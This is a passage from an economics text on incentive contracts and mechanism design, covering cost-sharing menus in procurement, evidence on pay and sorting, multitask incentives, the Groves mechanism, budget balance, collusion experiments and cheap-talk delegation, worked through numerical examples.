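| 105 | 100 | 1.25 | 50% |

The contract in the top row is a fixed price of 98.75. Chen's menu for salespeople and Ofgem's matrix follow the same pattern.

Laffont and Tirole (1988) describe the linear sharing of overruns as one of the main findings of their earlier paper. Linear sharing is useful because real costs also depend on luck. Suppose steel prices are equally likely to raise or lower the cost by 3. The contractor's average payoff under each linear contract stays the same, so if it doesn't mind risk, it chooses the same contract and makes the same effort. Under the strict target of 100, the same bad luck would cost it the whole fee. But linear sharing can raise the average outlay. With only two possible baselines, replacing the strict target with half-and-half sharing raises it from 98.75 to about 99.4, because a contractor with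 the easy job could take that contract and profit by beating the target.

Some economists say this model has only "false moral hazard". Because the final cost is exactly type minus effort, a contractor that lies about its type must exert one particular level of effort to match the cost it announced. Gottlieb and Moreira (2022) explain in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard* that this reduces the problem to pure adverse selection. When results depend on luck, an agent can both lie and choose a different level of effort, like the manager who claimed a hard market and left the suppliers alone.

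### How simple a contract can be

Few buyers offer a whole schedule of cost-sharing contracts. In *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, Rogerson (2003) studied a menu with two options, a fixed price and cost reimbursement. If all baselines in a range are equally likely and effort costs are quadratic, as in the example, this menu saves at least three-quarters as much as the best menu, compared with reimbursing everyone.

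Suppose the baseline can be anything from 100 to 110. Reimbursing everyone costs the buyer 105 on average. The best two-item menu has a fixed price of 100, which contractors with baselines up to 105 accept, and it reduces the average cost to 103.75. The best full menu reduces it only slightly more, to 103.33. If the range is 100 to 105, every contractor accepts the fixed price, and the buyer still gets 86% of the possible saving.

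The result depends on how costs are distributed. In *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts*, Chu and Sappington give a case in which the two-item menu achieves less than 20% of the possible saving. In the example, baselines would run from 100 to 150, with half of them in about the top sixth of that range. The two-item menu gets either full effort or none from each contractor. To get any effort from the many contractors with high baselines, the buyer would have to set a price that gave the others a large windfall.

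Chu and Sappington replace the fixed price with a lump sum plus reimbursement of a set fraction of the cost. This contract secures more than 80% of the possible saving in the difficult case, and over 73% for every distribution in the family they study. With baselines from 100 to 105, it secures 96%, and the contractor pays three-quarters of its own costs. So a buyer who knows little about contractors' costs would probably gain more by choosing a good sharing rate than by adding items to the menu. Garrett defends Rogerson's menu because it minimises the largest average payment a buyer might have to make when the buyer doesn't know how burdensome effort is to the contractor.

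In practice, buyers rarely offer even two contracts to choose from. Gottlieb and Moreira cite evidence that most construction contracts are variants of either a fixed price or cost-plus, which reimburses costs and adds a fee. Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis, in *Incentive versus Transaction Costs*, explain this by the cost of designing a project in detail beforehand. Complex projects have incomplete designs, so the parties will have to change the plans later. Cost-plus is better for these projects, despite its weak incentives, because renegotiating a fixed price is expensive. *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs* adds that bidders for large infrastructure projects charge heavily for bearing uncertainty, which may cancel the efficiency gains from strong incentives even if nobody renegotiates. Brown and Sappington (2018) model small-scale energy projects in *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing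 Policies to Motivate the Efficient Implementation* and find that giving a utility a choice of cost-sharing rates usually gains very little.

### When one contract beats any menu

Gottlieb and Moreira show that a menu can even make the principal worse off. They assume that the agent doesn't mind risk and has limited liability, meaning pay can't fall below zero.

In an example adapted from theirs, a firm hires someone to lead a project that either succeeds or fails. A strong leader who works hard succeeds two times in three, and her effort costs her 30. A weak leader who works hard succeeds one time in three, and her effort costs her 20. Neither succeeds without hard work. If the firm could see effort, it would offer a choice between a bonus of 45 for success, which the strong leader would take, and a flat 20 for hard work, which the weak leader would take. Neither would earn any rent. When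 effort is hidden, anyone can take the flat 20 and do nothing. The firm then needs a bonus of 60 to make the weak leader work, and the strong leader takes it too, earning on average 10 more than her effort costs her.

Adding more contracts would not help the firm. From any menu of salaries and bonuses, it can remove every contract except the one with the largest bonus, and nobody will quit, because pay is never negative and leaders are free to make no effort. Each leader had been choosing the contract that paid her most for the effort she intended to make, so the remaining contract pays her no more for that effort. The larger bonus can only increase her effort, which benefits the firm as long as success is worth more than the bonus.

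With more than two outcomes, the argument works only if every type agrees on which contracts give stronger incentives. Suppose hard work costs 50 and raises a chemist's chance of a patent, or an engineer's chance of a working prototype, from a quarter to a half. Each also has a one-in-four chance of achieving the other result by luck. The firm can let each choose between 200 for a patent and 200 for a prototype, at an average cost of 100. A single contract that motivated both would have to pay 200 for either result and would cost 150 on average.

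The result also fails if agents dislike risk, since a contract with a small bonus then gives them insurance. Without limited liability, deleting a contract may lead some types of agent to turn down the job, which is why the menu in Laffont and Tirole's example is worth having. But many real contracts limit the agent's losses, so Gottlieb and Moreira's result seems a plausible explanation for some of the missing menus.

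*Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (Liu, 2025) lets the agent choose any probability distribution over outputs, at a cost. The principal can then vary the range of outputs that a contract rewards as well as how strongly it rewards them. Liu finds that either a single contract rewarding the whole range is best, or the principal should stop rewarding some high outputs in the less productive type's contract or some low outputs in the more productive type's.

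### Why a fixed share is robust

In 2015 Carroll gave a different argument for simple pay. The principal knows some of the things an agent could do but fears there are others, and judges each contract by its worst possible result.

Suppose headquarters knows of one method, which produces 50 or 150 with equal chance and costs the manager 25 in effort. Headquarters gives her half of whatever she produces. With that method her pay averages 50, which leaves her 25 after effort, so she will switch only to a method that pays her at least 25 on average. Output must then average at least 50, and headquarters keeps at least 25 on average. In this example, a half share gives headquarters the highest guarantee. A share of 40% guarantees it only 22.5, and one of 60% about 23.3.

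Now suppose headquarters instead pays her a bonus of 100 if output reaches 100. With the known method, this costs the same on average as the half share. But she may have found an effortless method that produces exactly 100 slightly more than a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. With the bonus, that method earns her more than 25 on average, so she switches, and headquarters pays her everything she produces. Under the half share, the method would have earned her only about 12.5.

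Carroll's proof covers every possible contract, and a share does well because the manager can gain only if headquarters gains too. But a principal with good information about the agent's options gives up profit by preparing for the worst. *Distributionally Robust Principal-Agent Problems and Optimality of Contract Menus* (Zhang, 2023) covers cases where the probabilities are only partly known, and gives a way to measure how far a simple menu of contracts falls short of the best one.

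### Solving the two problems separately

Economists understand hidden information and hidden effort fairly well one at a time. Combining them is harder because an agent can lie and then disobey. In *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, Castro-Pires, Chade and Swinkels (2024) offer a shortcut they call decoupling. An earlier version by Chade and Swinkels (2021) sets out the steps, which for a sales force would be as follows.

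1. Take one type of territory, one level of effort and one level of profit for the salesperson. Find the cheapest pay plan that gets this effort while leaving her this profit, as if the firm knew her territory. Repeat for every combination.
2. Treat the resulting costs as the firm's costs in an ordinary screening problem, and find the best effort and profit for each type.
3. Put back the pay plans from step 1.

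The firm must then check that no salesperson gains by claiming another territory and working at a different level from the one intended for it. The 2024 version provides simple tests for this. When the solution passes these tests, economists' results from studying each problem alone still hold.

The designer sometimes has to work out what action an agent would take after lying about their type. In *Who and How?*, Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2025) do this by writing down the agent's best action for every pair of a true type and a false report. When agents can choose any distribution of output, this gives a complete set of conditions for them to report honestly and take the action the contract recommends.

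Limited liability also makes the problems of hidden effort and hidden information interact. When only effort is hidden, limited liability leads the principal to accept less effort than is efficient. Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, find that adding hidden information can reduce this inefficiency for the most efficient agents, sometimes eliminating it, while increasing it for the least efficient.

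Computing the best contract can be hard even with one agent. In *Matching Tasks to Agents*, Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026) found a case where it stays manageable with any number of agents. There is one task, which can succeed or fail, and each agent privately knows both his chance of success and his cost of effort. His incentives depend only on the cost divided by the chance, which is the smallest payment for success that makes the effort worthwhile. This figure is 45 for the strong project leader and 60 for the weak one. The principal can treat it like a bid in an auction, as long as a higher figure never improves an agent's chance of getting the task. The best mechanism is also dominant-strategy truthful, at no extra cost.

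With several tasks, there may be no best mechanism. In one example with two agents and two tasks, the principal can always do slightly better by making certain assignments rarer and paying more for success in them. Bollini and colleagues instead compute a mechanism that comes as close as desired to the highest possible profit, provided the number of agents is fixed.

### Evidence that contracts sort people

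If people know their own ability, the contract an organisation offers should affect who joins and who stays. The best-known evidence comes from Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. In 1994 and 1995, under new management, it gradually moved its fitters from hourly wages to piece rates. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, compared their output before and after the change.

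The new plan paid each fitter the piece rate or roughly the old wage, whichever was higher. Lazear's theory predicts that this will attract better workers without driving away the slower ones. Under an hourly wage, everyone does the minimum the firm will accept, and the most able may leave for a job that pays for their speed. The piece rate gives fast fitters a reason to stay and work harder, and the guarantee keeps slow fitters' pay at about its old level.

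Output per worker rose by about 36%. More than half of the increase came from the same people producing more, and part of the rest came from keeping and hiring more productive fitters. Fitters received about half of their own gains in higher pay. The version published in 2000 put the increase at 44% and reported that profits also rose. Safelite did not assign the new plan at random, so other changes under the new managers may explain some of these gains. Fitting windscreens is also unusually easy to measure. Lazear concludes that the method of pay matters, but not that piece rates are always good, since hourly wages may bring better quality and need less monitoring.

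Christina Brown and Tahir Andrabi measured sorting more directly in an experiment in Pakistan. According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, it covered 243 private schools, where nearly 30% of teachers left each year. Brown and Andrabi first asked teachers to choose between a flat wage and a raise that depended on performance, and warned them that they might not get their choice. They also asked teachers how much they thought they improved their pupils' scores and how they felt about risk. They then gave teachers their chosen contract in a random subset of schools and assigned contracts at random in the others.

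In the schools with random assignment, some teachers who wanted a flat wage got performance pay, and vice versa. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of the contract from differences between the teachers who preferred each one. Better teachers were more likely to choose performance pay, and so were those who responded to it most strongly. Brown and Andrabi estimated that, with this sorting included, performance pay raised test scores by about twice as much as it did among existing staff. An organisation that tests a bonus only on its current employees may underestimate the bonus's effect over several years of hiring.

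### When pay rewards only part of the job

All these contracts assume that the principal can measure what it wants. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied agents who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which produce measurable results. Tying pay closely to results on a measured task then draws effort away from the others.

Suppose a teacher willingly works 40 hours a week for a flat salary and does not mind how she divides them. Her school wants practice for tests and work on skills that the tests miss, and it values her week at the hours spent on one times the hours spent on the other. If she divides her time equally, as the school asks, the value is 400. Even a small bonus for test scores gives her a reason to spend all 40 hours on practice, which makes the value zero. A large bonus might get her to work 50 hours, but she would spend them all on practice. The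 school therefore does best to pay no bonus for test scores, even though it can measure them perfectly.

The example is extreme, because one task is worthless without the other. In less extreme cases some bonus is worth paying, but the harder the other tasks are to measure, the smaller it should be. An organisation can also put the measurable and unmeasurable tasks in separate jobs and pay strong bonuses only in the first. The same problem arises with the contractor on a fixed price of 96.25, because it keeps every dollar it saves by using cheaper materials. If the buyer cannot check quality, it may do better to share costs even with the most efficient contractor.

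Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, tested this in 230 Pakistani schools. They randomly assigned schools to pay teachers based on pupils' test scores, based on managers' evaluations, or regardless of performance. Both kinds of performance pay raised test scores by similar amounts, but pupils did worse on other outcomes when pay depended on test scores than when it depended on managers' evaluations. In slides on the project, Brown and Andrabi (2020) add that test scores depend partly on luck. Paying for them therefore exposes teachers to risk, which limits how strong the bonus should be.

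The formula that turns many pupils' scores into one bonus can also affect which pupils get attention. If a school pays teachers for each pupil who passes, they gain most by helping those near the pass mark. Each formula implicitly gives some pupils more weight than others, so *Pay by Design* compares several in a randomised trial with mathematics teachers in 216 primary schools in western China.

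## Dividing shared resources among several divisions

A firm can write most of the contracts described so far with one agent at a time, because what a contractor or salesperson gets does not depend on what anyone else reports. That changes when several divisions want the same machine, budget or team of engineers.

Suppose three divisions want a machine that only one of them can use. It would add $60,000 to division A's profit, $50,000 to B's and $30,000 to C's. Each manager knows only her own figure and wants the highest profit for her division after any charge from headquarters. If the machine is free, all three managers will claim an enormous value. If the winner must pay whatever value she stated, A's manager will state less than $60,000 to keep some of the gain. If she states less than $50,000, the machine may go to B, where it is worth less.

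Headquarters can avoid both problems by giving the machine to the division with the highest stated value and charging it the second-highest. A then gets the machine, pays 50 and gains 10. Let p be the highest value that the other two managers state. A's manager gains from winning if p is below 60 and loses if it is above. If she states 60, she wins whenever that would benefit her and never when it would hurt her, so no other figure could do better. B's manager could win only by stating more than 60, and she would then pay 60 for a machine worth 50 to her. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for everyone. Economists call this a second-price auction, and William Vickrey analysed it in 1961.

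The charge of 50 is also the profit the other divisions give up when A takes the machine. A rule based on that idea works for many other decisions.

### The Groves mechanism

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considered a firm whose divisions affect one another only through decisions made at headquarters. The managers report what they know, and headquarters chooses the decision with the highest total reported profit. Each manager then receives her own division's actual profit plus the other divisions' profits as calculated from their managers' reports. Headquarters may also subtract a fixed charge.

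In symbols, let d be the decision, θᵢ the true type of manager i, and rⱼ the report of manager j. If vⱼ is division j's profit, manager i receives

vᵢ(d, θᵢ) + Σ vⱼ(d, rⱼ) − hᵢ,

where the sum covers all the other managers and hᵢ is a charge that her own report cannot affect.

Headquarters chooses d to maximise vᵢ(d, rᵢ) + Σ vⱼ(d, rⱼ). If manager i reports honestly, rᵢ equals θᵢ, and this sum is exactly what she receives, apart from the charge. Headquarters therefore makes the decision she would have made herself, and a false report cannot lead to a better one for her. This holds whatever the others report.

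To get the second-price auction, headquarters charges each manager the profit the others would have reported without her. Without A, the machine would have gone to B for a profit of 50, so A's manager receives 60 + 0 − 50 = 10. B's manager receives 0 + 60 − 60 = 0, as does C's.

The rule also works for decisions that affect everyone. Suppose headquarters must choose one of two software systems for all three divisions. Division A values the first system at 60 more than the second, while B values the second at 50 more than the first and C values it at 30 more. Headquarters picks the second, since 80 exceeds 60. Without B it would have picked the first, so B pays 30, the net loss to A and C from switching to the second. By the same reasoning, C pays 10. A did not change the decision, so it pays nothing.

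Groves compared his rule with the ordinary arrangement in which a worker receives a wage for doing the right thing and loses the job otherwise. That arrangement requires headquarters to know what the right thing was. Under the Groves mechanism, headquarters needs only the reports and each division's profit, and it never has to check the reports for accuracy. Groves also showed that a firm can present the payments as prices for the resources each division receives. These prices generally differ between divisions, but if the divisions are all alike, they all face the same price schedule, which includes a quantity discount.

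In *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm*, Groves and Loeb (1979) apply the idea to decisions such as pricing, the allocation of funds and the level of company-wide research.

### Why not just share the profits?

A simpler plan would pay every manager a share of the whole firm's actual profit, say 10%. If all three managers are honest, A gets the machine and each manager earns 6. If B's manager alone claims 70, B gets the machine, the firm makes only 50, and each manager earns 5. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium.

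Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If A's manager expects the other two to add 40 to their figures, she should add 40 as well, or the machine will go to B on a claim of 90. Once everybody adds 40, the machine again goes to A and nobody has a reason to change. Headquarters loses nothing as long as all three exaggerate by the same amount. But if a manager misjudges how much her colleagues will exaggerate, the machine can go to the wrong division. Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes (2006), in *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting*, work out a two-division case in which a manager's best exaggeration equals the average exaggeration she expects from her colleague.

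The Groves mechanism removes this guesswork by paying A's manager on the other divisions' reported profits instead of their actual ones. If B's manager claims 90, A's manager is paid as if B would make 90 with the machine, so she has no reason to correct for the exaggeration.

### Making the payments balance

When A pays 50 for the machine, the money leaves the three divisions. An owner at headquarters can keep it, but the members of a joint venture or partnership have nobody to give it to. Without the charges the problem is worse, because the rule then pays B's and C's managers 60 each, on top of the 60 that A makes.

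Headquarters cannot return the money in equal shares, because B's manager would then receive a third of whatever A paid and could raise her refund from 16.7 to 19.7 by stating 59 instead of 50. A refund is safe only if the manager who gets it cannot influence it. Headquarters could give each manager a third of the second-highest value stated by the *other* two. A's and B's managers would then get 10 each and C's would get 16.7. This returns 36.7 of the 50 and keeps honesty dominant, but leaves a surplus of 13.3. As d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet explain in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, mechanisms that make honesty dominant generally leave the centre with a budget problem.

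Their own solution, the expected-externality mechanism, is only Bayesian incentive compatible. Each manager receives a payment equal to the average benefit her report brings to the others, given what they are likely to report, and the others fund that payment.

Suppose only two divisions want the machine, and each division's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 60. If the first manager reports r, the second division gets the machine whenever its value is above r. The second division's average profit from the machine is therefore (3,600 − r²)/120, which is 30 if she reports 0, 22.5 if she reports 30, and 0 if she reports 60. The second manager pays her this amount, and she pays him the amount that corresponds to his report, so headquarters neither pays nor collects anything. If she reports 60 and he reports 30, she gets the machine and pays him 22.5, and he pays her nothing.

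A manager with a true value of v who reports r expects

v × r/60 + (3,600 − r²)/120 − 20,

where r/60 is her chance of winning and 20 is what she pays her colleague on average. This is largest when r equals v. If her value is 30, honesty earns her 17.5, while reporting either 20 or 40 earns 16.7.

The drawback of balancing the budget is that honesty is best only on average. A manager with a value of 60 who found out that her colleague would report 30 could report 31 and pay him about 0.5, instead of the 22.5 she would pay if she reported honestly. Headquarters also has to know how likely each value is, which the second-price auction did not require. According to d'Aspremont and Cremer's *Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, a designer can nearly always build an efficient Bayesian mechanism from a Groves mechanism and a second set of payments whose only purpose is to balance the budget.

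### Trade between two divisions

The expected-externality mechanism can leave a manager worse off than if she had stayed out. This matters most when one division already owns the resource and can refuse to give it up.

Myerson's example of a mediated sale covers this case. The object is worth 0 or 80 to the seller and 20 or 100 to the buyer, and all four combinations are equally likely. The two should trade unless the object is worth more to the seller, which happens only when the values are 80 and 20. Myerson calls a trader who would accept a wide range of prices "weak" and any other trader "strong", so the seller is weak at 0 and the buyer is weak at 100.

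Setting the price halfway between the stated values fails because a seller who values the resource at 0 gains 45 on average by claiming 80, but only 30 by being honest. In one equilibrium, the seller always claims 80 and the buyer is honest. They then fail to trade when the seller's value is 0 and the buyer's is 20, although they should trade in this case, which arises one time in four.

A better plan has to make the weak types' lie less profitable. Keep the price of 50 when both are weak. When exactly one is weak, let them trade with probability q at a price that gives the weak trader a profit of y. A strong trader will take part only if y is at most 20, because the gain from such a deal is only 20. A weak trader will be honest if

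½ × q × y + ½ × 50 ≥ ½ × q × (100 − y),

which simplifies to q ≤ 25/(50 − y). Raising y to its limit of 20 allows the highest possible q, which is 5/6.

| | Buyer says 20 | Buyer says 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller says 80 | No trade | Trade at 80 with probability 5/6 |
| Seller says 0 | Trade at 20 with probability 5/6 | Trade at 50 |

A weak trader now averages 33.3 whether it lies or tells the truth. Half the time, exactly one trader is weak, and one in six of those deals falls through, so the plan loses a worthwhile trade with probability 1/12. This loses an average gain of 1.7 out of a possible 35.

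If headquarters can order both divisions to take part, it can avoid even this loss. It sets the price at 25 when the divisions honestly report values of 0 and 20, and at 75 when they report 80 and 100. Every worthwhile trade then goes ahead, and weak traders have just enough reason to be honest, but a strong trader sometimes loses 5. If the divisions may refuse, headquarters can instead add 10 of its own money whenever exactly one trader is weak, so that the strong trader breaks even and the weak one makes 30. This subsidy costs headquarters 5 on average and preserves trades worth 1.7. A firm that regards the subsidy as a transfer to its own divisions may think it worthwhile, but an outside mediator would not.

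Suppose a buyer's and a seller's values for an object are independent, each can fall anywhere within a range, and the ranges overlap. In 1983 Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can then have an equilibrium in which the two trade whenever the buyer values the object more, both take part willingly whatever their values, and nobody outside puts in money.

Suppose an object is worth w to the seller and v to the buyer, and v is larger. Under the Groves mechanism, the buyer pays w and the seller receives v. Each does best by reporting its value honestly, whatever the other reports. Headquarters must make up the difference, v − w, which is the entire gain from the trade.

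Every efficient rule needs an average subsidy of at least 1/6, the amount the Groves mechanism needs and as much as the average gains from trade. By the envelope formula, once the rule for when to trade is fixed, the need to keep reports honest determines how a trader's average profit changes from one type to the next. Any two efficient rules can therefore differ, on average, only by a fixed sum for each trader. But a seller with a value of 1 and a buyer with a value of 0 already make nothing under the Groves mechanism, so charging sellers or buyers a fixed sum would drive that type away. Without a subsidy, the double auction described earlier is the best the two divisions can do, and it captures about 84% of the possible gains from trade.

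### Using what managers know about each other

All of these results assume that one manager's type reveals nothing about another's. But divisions often buy the same materials or sell in the same markets, so a manager whose project is cheap has reason to think that her colleague's is too. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Cremer and McLean (1988) showed that a seller can use such links against bidders, in some cases earning as much on average as if it knew exactly what each bidder was willing to pay.

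Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, applies the result to capital budgeting. Return to the project that costs 100 or 120 and is worth 150, and suppose two managers have one each. Either cost is equally likely, but there is an 80% chance that the two are the same. Headquarters funds both projects and makes each manager's budget depend only on what her *colleague* says. Let x be her budget if the colleague reports 100, and y if he reports 120. To leave neither type any rent, the budgets must satisfy

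0.8x + 0.2y = 100 and 0.2x + 0.8y = 120.

Headquarters can solve this by giving each manager a budget of 93.3 if her colleague reports a cost of 100 and 126.7 if he reports 120. Her own report does not affect her budget, so she gains nothing by lying. Whether her cost is 100 or 120, her budget equals it on average, and headquarters nets 40 per project, as it would if it knew every cost. If the managers' costs were not correlated, it could net only 30.

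The method requires larger and larger payments as the link between the two costs becomes weaker.

| Chance that the two costs match | Budget if colleague says 100 | Budget if colleague says 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.3 | 126.7 |
| 60% | 60 | 160 |
| 51% | −390 | 610 |

At 51%, headquarters would fine a manager 390 if her colleague has a cheap project and give her 610 if he does not, although her own project costs at most 120. The budgets are also very sensitive to mistakes in the percentage. If headquarters uses the 60% row but the true figure is 70%, a manager with a cheap project expects a budget of only 90 and refuses. If the true figure is 50%, a manager with an expensive project expects 110 and refuses. The scheme also encourages collusion, because two managers with cheap projects can both say 120, and each helps her colleague by doing so without losing anything herself.

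Crémer and McLean did not believe that sellers could really do this. In a passage Glover quotes, they call the result counterfactual and suggest that real auctions may be simpler because the necessary information is costly to gather. According to *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003), the result fails if bidders dislike risk or have limited liability, or if their payments can depend only on their bids, as they do in most popular auctions. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, trace the result to an assumption about which beliefs are possible. The budgets in the example work because a manager's beliefs about her colleague reveal her own cost. If a manager with a cheap project and one with an expensive project could hold the same beliefs, no bet on the colleague's report could distinguish them.

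Glover's version is more realistic if headquarters must always give honest managers enough money for their projects. The best policy is then one of three, and in the example it is to rank the projects against each other. Headquarters gives each manager 100 if both report 100, and 120 if both report 120. If they disagree, the manager who reported 100 gets 120 and the other gets nothing. Headquarters nets 35 per project, less than the 40 of the extreme scheme but more than the 30 it would get by paying 120 to everyone. It turns down an expensive project only when the other manager reports a cheap one, because that report makes a claim of 120 more suspicious. Companies commonly rank projects in this way, and Glover's explanation applies even if they are not short of capital.

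### Collusion and effort

The Groves mechanism makes honesty the best choice for each manager acting alone, but managers can often gain by lying together. In the auction for the machine, B's manager could agree to state 30 instead of 50. A would then pay 30 instead of 50, and the two managers could split the saving if they had a way to do so, such as taking turns.

In the software example, managers can collude without such a deal. Suppose B and C would gain only 20 and 10 from the second system, while A would gain 60 from the first, so headquarters should choose the first. If B's and C's managers both claim 100, headquarters chooses the second. Neither manager pays a charge, because headquarters would have chosen the second system even without her claim. Neither has a reason to break the agreement, because as long as the other claims 100, she gets the system she wants without a charge, whatever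 she claims herself. The firm ends up 30 worse off than it would have been with the first system.

Hidden effort causes a separate problem. Few firms could give every manager the full profit of her own division, so they would pay a fraction of the Groves formula. Suppose the fraction is 10%, and A will make 60 from the machine only if its manager does extra work that she would pay 4 to avoid. Counting her effort, the machine is worth 56 in A and 50 in B. But she receives only 6 if A gets the machine, which leaves her 2 after her effort, compared with 5 if B gets it. She will therefore report a low value so that B gets it. A larger fraction would correct this, but it would also have to apply to the other divisions' reported profits, which would increase what managers could gain by colluding.

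Profit sharing has the same weakness in this example, since she would earn 10% of B's 50 without doing the work. Cohen and Loeb (1984), in *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard*, found that managers under profit sharing may misreport to get less capital and therefore less work. Cohen and Loeb were able to adapt the Groves mechanism so that it still has a dominant-strategy equilibrium when results do not depend on luck and headquarters wants the highest profit before managers' pay. Headquarters then in effect treats the managers' effort as a cost to the firm. But Arnold and colleagues cite later analyses, by Chandra Kanodia and others, in which the Groves mechanism is not the best choice when effort is hidden.

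Sharing profits also weakens effort because each manager receives only a small part of what her work adds. *Resource Allocation and Firm Scope* (2006) builds a theory of mergers on this. It argues that joining two firms makes it easier to move resources to where they are most useful, but that getting honest information from the division managers weakens their incentives to work. Migrow and Squintani point out that someone must also acquire the information. Paying managers as a team may help them share what they know but give each less reason to learn anything. Paying them for outperforming one another can give them more reason to learn but make them less willing to share.

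### A laboratory test

In theory, the Groves mechanism gets more honest reports than profit sharing when effort is not an issue. Arnold and colleagues tested this with 198 students and employees of a German technical university. Each participant managed one of two divisions, and a computer acted as headquarters, dividing 120 units of a resource between them. Each round, participants learned their own division's productivity, on a scale from 1.4 to 2.1, and then reported a productivity figure to headquarters. They practised for 12 rounds against a computer and then played 10 rounds for money with the same anonymous partner.

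Under the Groves mechanism, a manager earned 10% of her own division's actual profit and 10% of her partner's reported profit. If both divisions had a productivity of 1.8, the managers earned 8.4 points each when both reported honestly and 10.2 each when both claimed 2.1. But a manager whose partner claimed 2.1 could earn 10.8 by reporting honestly. The managers therefore faced a prisoner's dilemma, since each did best by being honest but both earned more if they both lied.

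The experiment had five treatments, with about 40 people in each. Two used the Groves mechanism, one with an anonymous chat before each report and one without. Two used profit sharing, also with and without the chat. The fifth added audits to the Groves mechanism with chat. Each manager had a 10% chance of being audited in each round, and an audited manager lost that round's points if her report was false. The last column below shows how much less headquarters kept per round, on average, than it would have with honest reports, after paying the managers but before any cost of auditing. With honest reports, it would have kept about 68 a round.

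| Treatment | Truthful reports | Overstatements | Headquarters' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, no chat | 44.47% | 36.58% | 3.03 |
| Groves, chat | 21.50% | 72.75% | 4.15 |
| Groves, chat and audits | 64.25% | 30.50% | 2.04 |
| Profit sharing, no chat | 48.75% | 32.00% | 1.26 |
| Profit sharing, chat | 73.25% | 18.75% | 0.63 |

Without the chat, most of the false reports under the Groves mechanism seem to have been mistakes or attempts to be kind. Only one of the 19 pairs clearly colluded. When asked afterwards which report would be best in a single round if they already knew their partner's, only 63% of participants chose the honest one.

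When managers could chat, their misreports came from collusion rather than mistakes. Partners almost always told each other their true productivity and then agreed on what to tell headquarters. They could not enforce these agreements, but about 96% of the reports covered by an agreement to lie followed it. This cooperation lasted, although standard theory predicts that it will collapse because nobody has a reason to keep a promise in the last round. The average overstatement was larger in the second five rounds than in the first five, and 23 of 24 reports in the last round followed the agreement. With audits, managers agreed less often to lie, but they kept about 94% of the agreements they made.

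Under profit sharing, the chat helped headquarters. It raised the share of pairs in an average round from 30% to 75% for reports that were in equilibrium and divided the resource efficiently. Managers who had exchanged their true figures could not profit at headquarters' expense, because they earned the most when the firm did.

Profit sharing with chat cost headquarters significantly less than any version of the Groves mechanism. The evidence is weaker where managers could not talk, because the difference between 1.26 and 3.03 could be due to chance, as could the difference between profit sharing without chat and the Groves mechanism with audits. The researchers also ran the experiment as two separate studies, with the first two Groves treatments in one and the remaining three treatments in the second. But the second study contains a fair comparison on its own, and in it profit sharing with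 chat did better than the Groves mechanism with audits.

In earlier experiments, the Groves mechanism had done better against rival schemes. Arnold and colleagues report that in 1990 William Waller and Rachel Bishop found 48% truthful reports under it, close to the 44% in Arnold's experiment, and a better result than paying managers on their own division's profit. In 1994 Chee Chow, Mark Hirst and Michael Shields found more honesty under the Groves mechanism than under either divisional profit or a scheme like Weitzman's. In 2000 Chow and two other colleagues found that it produced less misreporting than another truth-inducing scheme, but more than divisional profit combined with audits. None of these studies found much collusion. However, the rival schemes were not designed for divisions that compete for the same resource, and they give managers no reason to be honest in that situation.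 Profit sharing does give them a reason, so comparing the Groves mechanism with it was a harder test.

A laboratory study with small stakes can show that people may not see or follow a dominant strategy, even after 12 practice rounds. It is weaker evidence of how often division managers would collude. Managers have more than ten rounds to learn the formula and more money at stake, which should reduce mistakes. But they meet in person, work together for years and can repay favours outside the scheme, which should make collusion easier. Agreeing on a lie might be much harder for twenty division heads than for two people, who can do it in a minute and a half of chat.

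The experiment also left out effort, so the main objection to profit sharing did not apply. If twenty divisions split a bonus pool equally, a manager whose hard work adds $1,000 to the pool receives only $50 of it.

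## Choosing how much to delegate when pay cannot depend on reports

Under profit sharing and the Groves mechanism, a manager's pay depends on the decision her report leads to. Many organisations cannot arrange this, because a salary scale fixes her pay or the results arrive years after she has moved on. Headquarters can then influence her only through the decision, so it must choose how much of it to leave to her.

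Suppose a division needs a new plant. The right size is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, in units of €100 million, and only the manager knows it. She always wants the plant to be 0.1 larger than that, perhaps because a bigger plant makes her division more important. If the right size is θ and the plant's size is a, headquarters loses (a − θ)² and the manager loses (a − θ − 0.1)². If headquarters could charge her 0.2 per unit of size, as it charges divisions for a shared machine, she would choose the right size. Without payments, headquarters has four simple arrangements to choose from.

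### Four arrangements compared

If headquarters decides without asking, it builds the average size, 0.5, and its expected loss is the variance of the right size, 1/12 (about 0.083).

Headquarters can also ask the manager and then decide. Economists call this cheap talk, because her message costs nothing to send and commits nobody. If headquarters believed her, she would add 0.1 to the true figure. If it then subtracted 0.1, she would add more. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium she reveals only which of several ranges contains the right size. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof and supplied a correct one.

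In the plant example she can usefully say only "small" or "large". Let t be the right size at which she switches from one to the other. On hearing "small", headquarters builds t/2, the middle of the lower range, and on hearing "large" it builds (1 + t)/2. At the switching point she must be indifferent, so the size she wants there has to lie halfway between the two plants:

t + 0.1 = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = 0.3.

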